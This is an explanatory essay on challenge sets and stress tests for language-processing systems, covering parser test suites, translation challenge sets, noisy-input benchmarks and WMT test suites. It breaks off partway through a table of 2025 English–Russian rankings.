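# Challenge Sets and Stress Tests in Language Processing: Measuring Real-World Usefulness or Breaking Systems

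## What is a challenge set, and what can it be for?

A challenge set is a collection of test items for a language-processing system, such as a translator or a question-answering program, each chosen for what it tests. The more common kind of test is a random sample of text. Researchers have built challenge sets since the 1980s and for a long time called them "test suites".

Natural noise consists of errors that real people or devices make while entering input. Synthetic noise comes from a program that inserts errors into clean text. For *NoiseQA*, Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) recorded people reading questions aloud and ran the recordings through speech recognisers, as a voice assistant would. Google's recogniser turned "How many Panthers defense players were selected for the Pro Bowl?" into "how many Santa's defense players selected for the Pro Bowl", so the question-answering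 system never received the team's name. Typing usually does less harm. Someone retyping "What has a Lama determined to do?" produced "determied". Ravichander and colleagues count even genuine human misspellings as synthetic if a program inserts them into sentences where nobody made them.

Both questions come from SQuAD, a large collection of questions about Wikipedia. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, paid crowdworkers to read paragraphs and type questions about them. They had first randomly assigned 80% of the articles to training, 10% to development and 10% to the final test. The result is a random-sample test set, meaning that its items come from the same source as the training data and frequent cases dominate the score. Because every question was typed, a test built this way contains no speech recognition errors, however large it is.

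A random sample can also miss things that occur in the source but are rare. Suppose a certain construction appears in one question out of 2,000. A random draw of 1,000 questions then has a chance of (1999/2000)^1000, or about 61%, of containing no example. If it contains one, a system that always fails on the construction loses a tenth of a percentage point, too little to notice. A challenge set avoids this problem by deliberately collecting, say, fifty examples. Together they isolate one feature of language, called the phenomenon, such as negation or agreement between subject and verb.

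The Stanford linguist Potts, in the course slides *Analysis methods in NLP*, says that the standard evaluation ends with the developers reporting the test score as an estimate of the system's capacity to generalise. The estimate holds for more material from the same source, but users may send something else. A system's deployment distribution is the range of inputs it receives in actual use and how often each occurs. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of the field, warns that random splits can represent this distribution poorly and give optimistic estimates.

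Input errors are still a problem for language models. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) describes typing slips and transcription errors as byproducts of ordinary input, and reports that they lowered the accuracy of all five small open models tested. A buyer can't tell how much accuracy a model will lose to such errors from its score on clean text. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 models on sorting users' requests by purpose. The model with the highest accuracy on clean text lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typing errors as a closely related model did.

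### Four tasks

Most of the sets that matter here concern parsing, translation, inference or question answering.

A parser works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. It should find a structure for "He saw the boy" and none for "He the boy saw". Both examples come from *TSNLP* (Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues, 1996), which describes a European project to write test suites.

*A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (Isabelle, Cherry and Foster, 2017) includes the example "John misses Mary", which in French is "Mary manque à John", with the names swapped. A system that keeps the English order produces a fluent French sentence that means "Mary misses John".

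Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes a second sentence, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) pairs "I love the Cinderella story" with "I hate the Cinderella story", a contradiction. In another item, the premise that Tim has 350 pounds of cement entails the hypothesis that he has less than 750 pounds. Swapping the two sentences changes the label to neutral, because Tim could then have any amount below 750 pounds.

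In SQuAD-style question answering, the system gets a passage and a question and must copy the answer out of the passage. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". Longer answers can be partly right, so the usual score is F1, which measures the overlap between the system's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. Let P be the share of the system's words that appear in the correct answer, and R the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the system's. Then F1 = 100 × 2PR/(P + R). Suppose the correct answer is "monsoon trough" and the system returns "movement of the monsoon trough". The scoring ignores "the", and two of the remaining four words match, so P is 0.5, R is 1, and F1 is 67. The score for a whole test is the average over its questions.

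### Test suites and test corpora

*Test Suites for Natural Language Processing* (Balkan, Arnold and Meijer, 1993) distinguishes the two kinds of material developers had for testing a system in the early 1990s. A test corpus is a body of existing text, while a test suite is a list of sentences or fragments constructed for the purpose.

A test suite can cover the types of noun phrase one at a time, simplest first, and then combine them in a controlled way. In a corpus, several difficulties tend to occur in the same sentence, usually without annotation to separate them. The suite's writer chooses the vocabulary, so that a word missing from the system's dictionary is not mistaken for a failure of grammar. A suite can also include errors derived from correct phrases, such as "those heavy book", where the determiner and noun do not agree, to test whether the system detects them.

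Ill-formed items can expose failures that well-formed items miss. *Framework and Resources for Natural Language Parser Evaluation* (2007) describes suites whose users record results separately for grammatical and ungrammatical items. A parser that accepts any string of words could look flawless on a corpus of well-edited prose, but on such a suite it would score 100% on the grammatical items and zero on the ungrammatical ones.

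Lehmann and colleagues describe a suite as systematic and exhaustive, with control over the data and ill-formed items included. They say the main advantage of corpora is that the data occur naturally. This is a large advantage because a corpus shows how often phenomena occur, which a list of constructed sentences cannot do. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, describe the same trade-off for modern benchmarks. A data set that follows natural frequencies is useful for measuring the average case but may miss a wide range of phenomena.

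Balkan and colleagues, who were promoting test suites, reported the complaint that some of the phenomena in them "never ever occur in real life". How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to know. An improbable sentence can expose a faulty rule that may also cause errors in probable sentences. But if the construction never occurs in real use and the fault is confined to it, the failure affects no users. Part of Balkan and colleagues' remedy was to let frequency of occurrence guide the choice among the countless possible combinations and errors. They also acknowledged that it is hard to make sure a test corpus represents the larger body of text it came from.

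They concluded that test suites and corpora complement each other. Suites work best for syntax, where linguists know the range of phenomena fairly well, and for systems whose correct output the tester can specify in advance, such as grammar checkers. They suit translation less well, because a sentence rarely has a single correct translation, and working out what a pronoun refers to often takes several connected sentences, which a corpus already contains. Isabelle and colleagues took much the same position in 2017, when they proposed a hand-written challenge set for translation but said that random selection from real text "remains necessary in order to predict performance on new text".

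### Three purposes of evaluation

Balkan and colleagues reported a scheme from EAGLES, a European advisory group on standards for language engineering, that distinguishes evaluations by purpose. Diagnostic evaluation locates a system's deficiencies. Progress evaluation compares successive stages of the same system's development. Adequacy evaluation determines whether, and how far, a system meets requirements set beforehand.

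The misheard football question could serve any of these purposes. To diagnose the failure, a developer would test the two changes separately to see whether the system failed because the team's name was missing or because the recogniser had dropped the question mark. To measure progress, the developer would run last month's version and today's on the same few hundred transcripts. To judge adequacy, a company choosing a system for its voice assistant might require correct answers to nine out of ten spoken questions, and it would need transcripts that resemble what its own customers' speech will produce.

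Traditionally, developers used test suites for diagnosis, and users preferred corpora for judging adequacy. Balkan and colleagues thought this division was too neat. A developer who plans to sell a system has to care about its adequacy, and a customer who wants to know its future potential has reason to diagnose it, though usually without access to its rules. Test data for diagnosis or for measuring progress doesn't need to reflect how often phenomena occur in natural text, but data for judging adequacy for a particular use generally does.

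### Breaking a system or estimating its usefulness

A challenge set can therefore be built to break systems or to estimate how well they would serve their users. Its builders have to decide which aim to pursue and whether one set can serve both. The two aims call for different choices from the first step, selecting the items.

A stress test is a challenge set that tests a system on a chosen difficulty, often beyond what it would meet in normal use. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) credits Naik and colleagues with introducing the term to research on inference. They borrowed the idea from engineering, where a stress test runs a system "beyond normal operational capacity" to find its weaknesses and to confirm that it meets its specification. Stress tests can use text that no one would normally write, and one of theirs appends "and true is true" to the premise five times.

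Ravichander and colleagues, by contrast, say they built their noisy questions to evaluate usefulness realistically, not to break systems. Their typing-error generator corrupts each word with a probability of 25%, while people who retyped the questions made errors in about 9% of the words. The researchers point out that a practitioner can set the rate to imitate real use or to make a stress test.

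Builders who want failures can also search for them directly. An adversarial example is an input altered or written so that a system gets it wrong while people still get it right. In the formal definition, which comes from image recognition, it is the altered input x′ closest to the original x that changes the system's output. For text, the meaning of "closest" is unclear, since replacing one word can reverse the sense of a sentence. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, therefore left the reading-comprehension question unchanged and added a distracting sentence to the passage, on the condition that a human reader would still give the original answer.

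The search may go further and select items by how one particular model, the target model, performs on them. In adversarial data collection, people write items and keep those that the target model gets wrong. In adversarial filtering, an automatic procedure removes items that are easy for models from an existing pool. (Some papers, including *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021), use "adversarial filtering" for both.) This kind of selection largely fixes the target model's score in advance. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) built the first round of its test set entirely from inference items that a model had got wrong, after other people had confirmed the labels. The model scored 0% on it, "by design", and 91.3% on an older random-sample test.

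Breaking a system and measuring its usefulness also require different scoring. Jia and Liang distinguish standard accuracy, the average over unaltered test items, from adversarial accuracy, the average after an adversary has altered each item. Their main adversary tries several distracting sentences and keeps the one that draws the worst answer, so the score approximates a worst case. An estimate of usefulness has to weight each condition by how often it arises. If a system answers 90% of clean questions and 60% of misheard ones correctly, and 5% of its questions are misheard, its expected accuracy is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 60, or 88.5%. If half are misheard, it is 75%. A challenge set can supply the 60%, but the share of misheard questions has to come from knowledge of the users.

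A single confirmed failure proves that a system can fail on a certain kind of input, which is enough for some purposes, such as security, but it doesn't show how often the system fails. A claim about usefulness is a claim about a rate, so it depends on how closely the test items resemble the distribution of inputs in deployment. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure, and the same score can be valid evidence of a weakness but poor evidence of how well a system serves its users. Few benchmark builders are able to make claims about usefulness directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

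A challenge set can simply assess a particular set of phenomena. Potts tells students, "The evaluation need not be adversarial per se". Such a set can test whether a system has learned anything about numerical terms, handles negation, or works with a new style or genre. It can also include items that the builder expects every system to get right, and a pass on those is a finding as well.

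## Why did parser builders write test suites, and what did they find?

In the 1980s parsers relied largely on grammar rules that linguists had written by hand, and a new rule could easily break sentences that the old ones handled. Rerunning the parser on a fixed list of short sentences after each change showed what had broken. A particularly popular list, *HP - NL Test Suite* (Flickinger, Friedman and colleagues, 1987), came from the computer company Hewlett-Packard. It grouped sentences about a small cast of office staff by grammatical topic. Those on the number of participants a verb requires ranged from "Abrams works" and "Abrams hired Browne" to "Abrams bet Browne five dollars that Chiang hired Devito". An asterisk marked sentences that a correct grammar should reject, such as "Abrams became in the office".

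Nerbonne, Netter and colleagues (1993) had the same purpose in *A Diagnostic Tool for German Syntax*, which catalogued the major sentence patterns of German to help developers find errors in the syntactic part of a system. Testers can diagnose some faults even without seeing a system's rules. Balkan's *Test Suites* (1994) describes a suite for grammar checkers whose author guessed what technology each type of error would require. A checker that only compares the verb with the noun just before it will wrongly flag "John and Mary are", so a false alarm there suggests that the program doesn't identify the whole subject.

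Suitability for users was also a concern from the start. The Hewlett-Packard suite labels its topics "core" or "periphery" as a rough guide to frequency, but Balkan warned that these labels were likely to vary with the type of text. Commands, for example, are rare in financial news but common in recipes. Balkan thought any suite needed weights relating its items to the frequency of phenomena in some type of text before it could become "a really useful evaluation tool". Lehrberger and Bourbeau had gone further in their 1988 guidelines for users of translation systems. They wanted test sentences to come from real texts and represent the user's own field, though they did not define "representative" concretely.

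### TSNLP

The TSNLP project, which ran from December 1993 to March 1996, aimed to replace such one-off lists with a resource that anyone could reuse. The team derived ill-formed items from well-formed ones by four operations. Replacement changes a form, as when "L'ingénieur vient" ("the engineer is coming") becomes "L'ingénieur viens", with a verb ending that belongs to "I" or "you". Addition inserts something the verb can't take, as in "Der Manager arbeitet den Vortrag", literally "the manager works the lecture". Deletion removes something the verb needs, so "Der Manager hält den Vortrag" ("the manager gives the lecture") becomes "Der Manager hält". Permutation changes the word order, so "He saw the boy" becomes "He the boy saw". An ill-formed item usually differs from its partner in one respect, so a developer whose parser accepts both knows which restriction the grammar lacks.

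By December 1995 the project had 4,618 items for English, 5,131 for French and 5,040 for German, compared with 3,000 in the Hewlett-Packard suite. Almost two thirds of the project's items were ill-formed. For agreement within German noun phrases, there were 1,732 ill-formed items and only 299 well-formed ones, because an article, an adjective and a noun can disagree in many ways. Such proportions reflect how many ways word forms can be combined, not how often people write those combinations. A pass rate over the whole suite therefore means little, and developers had to examine the results for each phenomenon separately.

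The items sat in a database with detailed annotations, so a developer could request, for example, all the grammatical sentences that test subject-verb agreement and have a pronoun as subject. Lehmann and colleagues argued that a suite gives interpretable results only if it is at least somewhat specific to the system and the user. They therefore reserved part of the database for user and application profiles, where a company could record how frequent or relevant a phenomenon was in its own field. These profiles could hold the weights that Balkan wanted, but users had to fill them in, and tools for finding the frequencies in corpora were still listed as future work when the project ended.

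The partners tried the suite on three products. The French aerospace company Aérospatiale ran it on a commercial French grammar checker. The checker did well on agreement but badly on complementation, meaning the objects and other phrases that a word requires. It often failed to notice ungrammatical items, and it could not fully analyse 19% of the items. Researchers at the University of Essex tested a controlled-language checker, a program that holds technical writers to a restricted form of English. Many of its rules concern particular words, while the suite concentrates on syntax, so the researchers had to write many new items. These exposed faults in the program and in the written descriptions of its rules.

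The third trial, at the German research centre DFKI, came closest to the intended use of test suites. The developers connected the German items directly to their parser, so after changing the grammar they could run the whole suite overnight and see the effect on coverage the next morning.

### How a single score displaced the suites

A test suite helps a developer decide what to fix. It is much less useful for deciding which of two parsers is better, because their grammars may divide the same easy sentence differently. In *A Procedure for Quantitatively Comparing the Syntactic Coverage of English Grammars* (1991), Black, Abney, Flickinger and colleagues observed that the known grammars of English seemed to differ on the elements of even the simplest sentences. Their procedure led to the Parseval scores, which compare a parser's output with a treebank, a collection of sentences with hand-checked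 parses. The tester calculates what share of the parser's phrases occur in the treebank's parse and what share of the treebank's phrases occur in the parser's output. The tester then combines the two shares into an F-score, using the same formula that question answering applies to words.

Researchers usually tested parsers on the *Wall Street Journal* articles in the Penn Treebank. Increasingly, parsers also learned their grammar, with probabilities attached, from the same treebank. Such a parser typically returns its best guess for any string of words, so there is little point in testing whether it rejects ungrammatical sentences. A single score on real sentences also made it easy to rank systems and report progress. Grammar writers kept using test suites. In *Copy of the Hewlett-Packard test suite?* (2008), Oepen told a colleague who was looking for the suite that Flickinger was still maintaining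 it for his work on a large computer grammar of English.

### Seven constructions in real sentences

By 2009 the best parsers scored above 90% on the Parseval measure when tested on the *Wall Street Journal*, and one had reached 92.1%. Rimell, Clark and Steedman (2009), in *Unbounded Dependency Recovery for Parser Evaluation*, thought these scores made parsing look closer to solved than it was. They tested parsers on links between words that can be far apart. In "the paper which I wrote", the paper is the object of "wrote", although objects in English normally follow the verb. Any number of clauses can come between the two, as in "the paper which she thinks he said I wrote", so linguists call the link an unbounded dependency.

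Rimell and colleagues chose seven constructions with such links. The table gives the percentage of sentences that contain each one, in the *Wall Street Journal* and in the Brown corpus, a mixed collection of American prose. The last column gives the lowest and highest percentages of these links that any of five parsers recovered.

| Construction | Example | *Wall Street Journal* | Brown | Links recovered |
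|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause | the paper which I wrote | 2.3 | 1.1 | 16.5–59.3 |
| The same without "which" or "that" | the paper I wrote | 2.7 | 2.8 | 1.1–65.9 |
| Subject relative clause | the instrument that measures depth | 10.1 | 5.7 | 53.7–82.1 |
| Free relative | I heard what she said | 2.6 | 0.9 | 17.9–76.2 |
| Object question | What city does she live in? | not counted | not counted | 27.5–41.2 (81.2 with a special model) |
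| Shared element on the right | Mary saw and Susan bought the book | 2.2 | 0.9 | 34.5–49.4 |
| Subject of an embedded clause | the responsibility which the government said lay with the voters | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.9–32.9 |

The questions came from an existing question-answering evaluation, and all the other test sentences came from the Penn Treebank. About half of the treebank sentences were from the *Wall Street Journal*, outside the sections that most of the parsers had trained on, and half were from the Brown corpus. The researchers searched the treebank's annotations for candidates and reviewed each one by hand. They collected about 100 sentences per construction and set aside 80 of each for testing, 560 in all.

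A parser got credit for a link if it connected the right two words and gave roughly the right relation, such as object rather than subject. Since every parser labelled relations in its own way, the scoring was slow and largely manual. It also counted only the correct links a parser found, with no penalty for false ones, so a program that linked every word to every other in every possible way would score 100%. Rimell and colleagues accepted this because they ran the parsers in their standard modes and assumed that other tests had already measured the false links.

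The five parsers recovered between 25.3% and 59.7% of the links. The C&C parser scored highest, using a separate model for questions. Without that model it recovered 53.6%, and the Enju parser was best at 54.4%. Both parsers use grammars designed with such links in mind. A third system, which recovered 35.7%, added links to the output of a parser whose improved version had achieved the 92.1%. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because Parseval counts phrases of every kind and this test counts a few selected links. Even so, nobody could have predicted the low figures from the high one. In the phrase "a sheaf of documents both sides can trust", none of the five parsers identified the object of "trust".

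These links make up a fraction of a percent of all the links between words, too few to affect an overall score much. But if the constructions occur independently of each other, more than one sentence in ten contains at least one.

Rimell and colleagues also had applications in mind. Question answering and information extraction, which turns text into records of facts, both depend on identifying who did what to whom. In their example, a system that mistakes the object question "What do frogs eat?" for a subject question looks for what eats frogs and answers "Herons". They wrote that users "will rightly reject any excuse" based on how rare such questions are. The argument is persuasive, but they did not run a question-answering system to find out how often a missed link produces a wrong answer.

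The set is hard, but nobody wrote its sentences to be hard or picked them because a parser had failed on them. The constructions were chosen because they are fairly frequent for constructions with unbounded links and are easy to identify. Their proportions are artificial, since the rarest construction has as many test sentences as the most common, but readers can correct for that using the frequencies in the table.

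The researchers also analysed C&C's errors on the sentences they had kept out of the test, where it missed 59 of 174 links. In 24 cases, the parser assigned a key word, usually the verb, to the wrong grammatical category. For example, its training data had no instance of "imagined" used as it is in "shadows that they imagined were Apaches". Another 21 errors came from ordinary ambiguity about which words belong together. In one sentence, a man carries in buckets of water from "the spring which he poured into the copper boiler", and the parser made "the spring" the object of "poured". The remaining 14 involved complex errors in the surrounding parse. Much of the difficulty was therefore not specific to unbounded links.

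The result for questions is the most encouraging. C&C's standard model recovered 27.5% of the links in object questions, while its question model recovered 81.2%. The low score reflected the parser's training data, and developers could fix the problem once they knew about it.

### Wikipedia, web text and the noun–verb set

Rimell and colleagues had left out dependency parsers, which connect words directly without building phrases, because the links these parsers return are all local. In 2010, Nivre and others showed that long-distance links can be partly worked out from the local ones. *Parser Evaluation over Local and Non-Local Deep Dependencies in a Large Corpus* (Bender, Flickinger and colleagues, 2011) included a dependency parser among the seven it tested. It also widened the test to ten phenomena, with 100 sentences for each from the English Wikipedia.

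Only three of the ten constructions involve long distances between related words. The others include verbs with particles ("threw out two baserunners"), the "it" that refers to nothing in "it is suggested that the flight crew were drunk", and the loosely attached phrase in "12 games, each team facing the other teams twice". In about 47 million sentences, the frequencies of the ten range from 5.16% for verbal gerunds ("accessing the website") to 0.07% for sentences like "Original copies are very hard to find".

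Most of the parsers handled gerunds and particles well. But no parser recovered more than 33% of the harder link in phrases like "each team facing the other teams twice", and each of the seven recovered less than 10% of at least one kind of link. Bender and colleagues concluded that parsers were missing more kinds of links than earlier work had suggested, including many local ones. They partly blamed the training data, because the Penn Treebank doesn't represent the inside of words like "gritty-eyed", and developers commonly strip out its markers for moved words before training.

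Their sentences are also natural, but they were filtered. The team found candidates by running Wikipedia text through the grammar that Flickinger maintains, so the set excludes any sentence in which that grammar overlooked the construction. They sensibly left the grammar out of the comparison. Two annotators then discarded sentences with typing errors or bad grammar, along with some that seemed too simple or too complex. The remaining sentences are real prose, but tidier than what many users write.

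Another way to make tests realistic is to run parsers on whole samples of web text, without singling out constructions. Petrov and McDonald (2012), in *Overview of the 2012 Shared Task on Parsing the Web*, report on a competition in which 11 sites submitted 20 systems. The best scored between 80% and 84%, far lower than parsers scored on newspaper text. Even labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on was only a little more than 90% accurate. A blog post on the results, *Graphs for SANCL-2012 web parsing results* (2012), lists the web sources as question-and-answer pages, newsgroups and reviews, and finds that accuracy on the *Wall Street Journal* correlated with accuracy on web text. A buyer could therefore use newspaper scores to choose between parsers, but those scores would have greatly overstated how well the chosen parser would work on web text. As with any corpus, the scores don't show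 what caused the errors.

Elkahky, Webster and colleagues combined the two approaches in *A Challenge Set and Methods for Noun-Verb Ambiguity* (2018). They studied taggers, which label each word with its part of speech, and collected more than 30,000 web sentences containing a word that could be a noun or a verb. Every tagger they tried mislabeled "flies" as a verb in "such as mites, flies, or aphids" and "Mark" as a noun in "Mark which area you want to distress". "Mark" is always a noun in the *Wall Street Journal* part of the treebank, so a tagger can always label it correctly there without using context.

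Four taggers that scored between 97.2% and 98.0% on the *Wall Street Journal* scored between 57.6% and 74.0% on the new set. Their order stayed the same, but the gap between the best and worst grew from less than one point to 16. People found the items fairly easy, and a majority of annotators agreed on 98.7% of them.

Elkahky and colleagues used natural text, but they kept mainly words for which an existing tagger gave noun and verb similar scores, and they removed easy contexts, such as a word after "the". That tagger resembled the one that came last, which did worse than the 70.1% achieved by giving each word its most common label. The selection may explain some of that deficit. The scores measure accuracy on difficult cases, so they are not a reason to expect a quarter or more of the nouns and verbs on an ordinary web page to be mislabeled.

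Unlike Rimell and colleagues, they also measured the effect on an application. A text-to-speech system has to identify "lives" as a noun or a verb to pronounce it correctly. The researchers improved the best tagger in two ways, with training examples like those in the set and with word representations from a language model trained on a billion words. The extra examples raised its score on the challenge set from 74.0% to 86.4%, but the share of correct pronunciations only from 95.9% to 96.2%. The word representations raised the challenge score less, to 82.1%, but pronunciation more, to 96.7%. Using both raised the challenge score to 88.9% and left pronunciation at 96.7%. Progress on the challenge set did carry over to the application, but the size of the gain on the set was a poor guide to the gain in pronunciation. None of these improvements made a noticeable difference on the *Wall Street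 Journal* test.

### Present models

None of these figures describes a current language model. Such a model can answer "What do frogs eat?" without producing a parse, so there is no list of links to compare with the treebank. A tester would have to turn each link into a question whose answer depends on it, such as what the man poured into the copper boiler. Current models routinely handle simple questions like this, so we can't assume they share the weaknesses of parsers from 2009. But fluent answers to a few examples don't establish an error rate for each construction. Testing on the old sentences may not establish one either, because the Penn Treebank and Wikipedia have been available for so long that a model may have seen the sentences in training. New sentences with the same constructions, taken from the kind of text the users write, would be better evidence.

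## What have challenge sets shown about machine translation?

Buyers of translation software usually can't see how a system works, so they have to judge it by its output. King and Falkedal (1990), in *Using Test Suites in Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, wanted to use test suites to help a translation service choose a system. They suggested one set of sentences to test which source-language constructions a system can handle, and another to test mismatches, where the two languages express the same thing with different constructions. English "Terry swam across the river" corresponds to French "Terry a traversé la rivière à la nage", literally "Terry crossed the river by swimming". A system can analyse the English correctly and still fail by translating it word for word.

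King and Falkedal also thought that testers should choose the inputs based on a corpus. This is sensible for a buyer, since a mismatch that never appears in the buyer's own documents shouldn't determine which system it buys.

### 108 sentences from English to French

By 2016, neural systems, which use a single network to produce a translation word by word, were replacing phrase-based systems, which assemble a translation from short phrases found in existing ones. Average scores showed that translation had improved, but not in what ways. To find out, Isabelle and colleagues wrote 108 English sentences whose closest French equivalents have a different structure.

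Some of the differences concern word forms. In "He demanded that you leave immediately", French needs the subjunctive "partiez", although the form of the English "leave" doesn't show this. Others depend on particular words, as with "swam across". The rest involve general sentence patterns. For example, "The girl whom he was dancing with is rich" has to become "La fille avec qui il dansait est riche", with the preposition moved forward. The set has 26 subcategories, nearly all with three or more sentences. The researchers kept the sentences short and, with two exceptions, used only words that occurred at least 100 times in their training text, so that rare words would not cause failures.

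Three bilingual native speakers of French judged the output. They saw four systems' translations together, unlabelled and in random order, and answered one yes-or-no question about each. For "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us", the question was whether the verb agrees with its subject. One system wrote "devraient nous avoir alertés", which wrongly suggests that the calls presumably did alert us, but the answer was yes because the verb is correctly plural. The judges ignored errors outside the tested construction and abstained if a system had avoided the construction. All three agreed on 89% of the outputs. The pass rate measures how well a system handles the selected constructions, so a system could score well with translations too poor to publish.

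The table gives the percentage of positive judgments. The last row gives BLEU scores on the 2014 test set of WMT, a yearly translation competition. BLEU is an automatic score for how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference.

| | Phrase-based | Phrase-based, with extra French text | Neural | Google's neural system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms | 16 | 16 | 72 | 65 |
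| Constructions tied to particular words | 42 | 46 | 52 | 62 |
| Sentence patterns | 33 | 33 | 40 | 75 |
| All sentences | 31 | 32 | 53 | 68 |
| BLEU | 34.2 | 36.5 | 36.9 | not measured |

The extra French text raised BLEU by 2.3 points and the challenge score by one point. Switching to a neural system raised BLEU by only another 0.4 points, but the challenge score by 21. Anyone who looked only at BLEU would have missed most of the change. The 21-point gain may overstate the improvement, because Isabelle and colleagues chose their examples partly from what they knew about the weaknesses of phrase-based systems. But neural systems were clearly better, and had already won or tied for first or second place in nine of the 12 translation directions at WMT in 2016.

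The results for subcategories were probably more useful to developers than the totals, because they gave developers specific problems to investigate. Google's system got all six sentences with a preposition at the end right, while the researchers' own neural system got none. Every system failed on "John misses Mary", on "swam across" and on sentences like "Caviar is eaten with bread", for which French uses "se mange", literally "eats itself". The phrase-based system translated half of the six common idioms acceptably and the researchers' neural system none, the only clear case in which the newer neural approach did worse. Google's system translated "I brushed my teeth" correctly in the first and third persons but not in the second, so it had not fully learned the rule. Most subcategories had only three to six sentences, too few to establish error rates.

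Isabelle and colleagues reserved random samples of real text for predicting performance, and their own challenge set illustrates why. Its sentences were short, so it could not reveal that neural systems got worse as sentences got longer, which other researchers had found.

### Contrastive pairs

Judging translations by hand limits a challenge set to about a hundred sentences and a handful of systems. Rico Sennrich proposed a method that needs no judges. A program inserts one error of a known type into a human translation, and the tester checks which version the system assigns a higher probability. Sennrich produced about 97,000 of these contrastive pairs for English to German. According to Isabelle and colleagues, the method showed that a model working with individual characters handled unseen words better but made new grammatical errors.

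The sentence about the mother's calls can serve as a worked example. The correct translation is "Les appels répétés de sa mère auraient dû nous alerter". For the corrupted version, the program replaces the plural "auraient" with the singular "aurait", which agrees with "mère" instead of "appels". A neural system assigns a translation y₁…yₙ of a source sentence x the probability

p(y₁…yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁).

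The first six words are identical, so their probabilities cancel. Suppose the system gives "auraient" a probability of 0.20 as the seventh word and "aurait" 0.05, and gives the remaining words the same probability after either. It then rates the correct version four times as probable and passes.

But the same system might give "devraient" a probability of 0.30 and "devrait" 0.35. If it picks the most likely word when translating on its own, it writes "devrait", a singular verb, and makes the error the pair was meant to test. Isabelle and colleagues made this objection in general terms, arguing that how a system ranks two given sentences need not reflect what it actually outputs. The method allows larger, faster tests and exact comparisons, but the tester no longer sees the translation a user would receive. It also requires access to the system's probabilities, which many commercial services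 do not provide.

Pairs work well for discourse, where the right translation depends on an earlier sentence. English "it" becomes "il" or "elle" in French, depending on the gender of the noun it refers to. In 2018 Bawden, Sennrich, Birch and Haddow wrote pairs in which each ambiguous sentence appears after two different contexts. The translation that is right after one context is wrong after the other, so a system that ignores context scores exactly 50%. Some systems with an added component for reading the previous sentence had improved their BLEU scores but still scored 50% on the pronouns. The best system reached 72.5%.

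### Typing errors, slang and speech

These sets all contain clean sentences, but much of the text people paste into a translator has errors. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Belinkov and Bisk added errors to French, German and Czech talks before translating them into English. The synthetic errors included swapped letters, scrambled words and typos from hitting a neighbouring key. For natural errors, they collected misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, then used a program to substitute them for the correct words. These are still synthetic by Ravichander and colleagues' definition. Both kinds of error made the translations much worse, even though people could read the text without much trouble.

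Belinkov and Bisk trained systems on noisy text. Training on one kind of error mostly helped with that kind, and systems trained only on synthetic errors still did poorly on natural ones. Training on a mixture that included natural errors made systems the most robust overall. Real misspellings often follow pronunciation or a half-remembered grammar rule, which shuffling letters does not imitate. So a developer who tests with artificial typing errors and then trains on them may end up with a system that passes the test but still fails on users' real misspellings.

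Another approach is to collect whole texts that contain people's own errors. In the same year, Michel and Neubig released MTNT, a set of Reddit comments with professional translations between English and French and between English and Japanese. Such comments contain misspellings, slang, abbreviations and missing punctuation in the combinations that occur in real writing.

RoCS-MT, which Bawden and Sagot first published in 2023, also uses English Reddit posts but adds a manually standardised version of each. Testers can translate both versions to measure how much the non-standard spelling lowers translation quality. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that some of the larger models handle such text better, but that systems still vary widely. They also report that some systems copied lengthened words such as "mooooorreeee"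 into the translation, and that the automatic metric wrongly rewarded them for it.

The main WMT test also contains some noisy input. For the speech portion in 2025, the organisers supplied 30- to 50-second recordings from YouTube videos along with automatic transcripts. Speech was the hardest type of text. From English to Estonian, for example, human judges gave the best system 96.8 out of 100 for fiction and 71.0 for speech. Kocmi and colleagues think transcription errors are the likely reason. The comparison exaggerates the difference, however, because the organisers deliberately picked difficult speech clips but had too little fiction to select difficult passages. Translation errors can also affect other systems, such as a question-answering system that receives a badly translated question.

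### The WMT test suites

In 2018 WMT introduced a procedure for testing all its entrants on specialised test suites. Anyone may submit source texts, which the organisers add to the main test. The developers run their systems on the combined set, and the organisers return the relevant translations to each suite's provider, who evaluates them with a method suited to that suite. The results can then be compared with a human ranking of the same systems on general text.

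WMT (2026) warns in its call for test suites that serious errors can be "hidden in the average" when the surrounding translation is good. Recent calls have been openly adversarial. The organisers named the 2025 round "Help us break LLMs vol. 2". A year earlier, Ármannsson, Hafsteinsson and colleagues (2024) submitted English–Icelandic suites of idioms and proper names, described in *Killing Two Flies with One Stone* as "an attempt to break LLMs".

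The main test has become harder too. In 2025 the organisers selected the most difficult news articles, speech clips and social media threads, using a model that predicts translation difficulty from the source text alone. Because the test is no longer a random sample, its scores do not estimate quality on average text. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, describes a test set based on the 2024 edition as mostly "solved" by the best systems and much easier than the 2026 test.

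Even on the harder test, large language models did very well in 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs, and in ten of those it matched or beat the human translation. Six test suites tested the entrants on narrower matters. The table compares the human ranking for English to Russian with the rankings from three of these suites.

| System | Human judges | Reddit posts | Linguistic suite | Gender balance |
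|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 13 | 1 | 4 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 16 |
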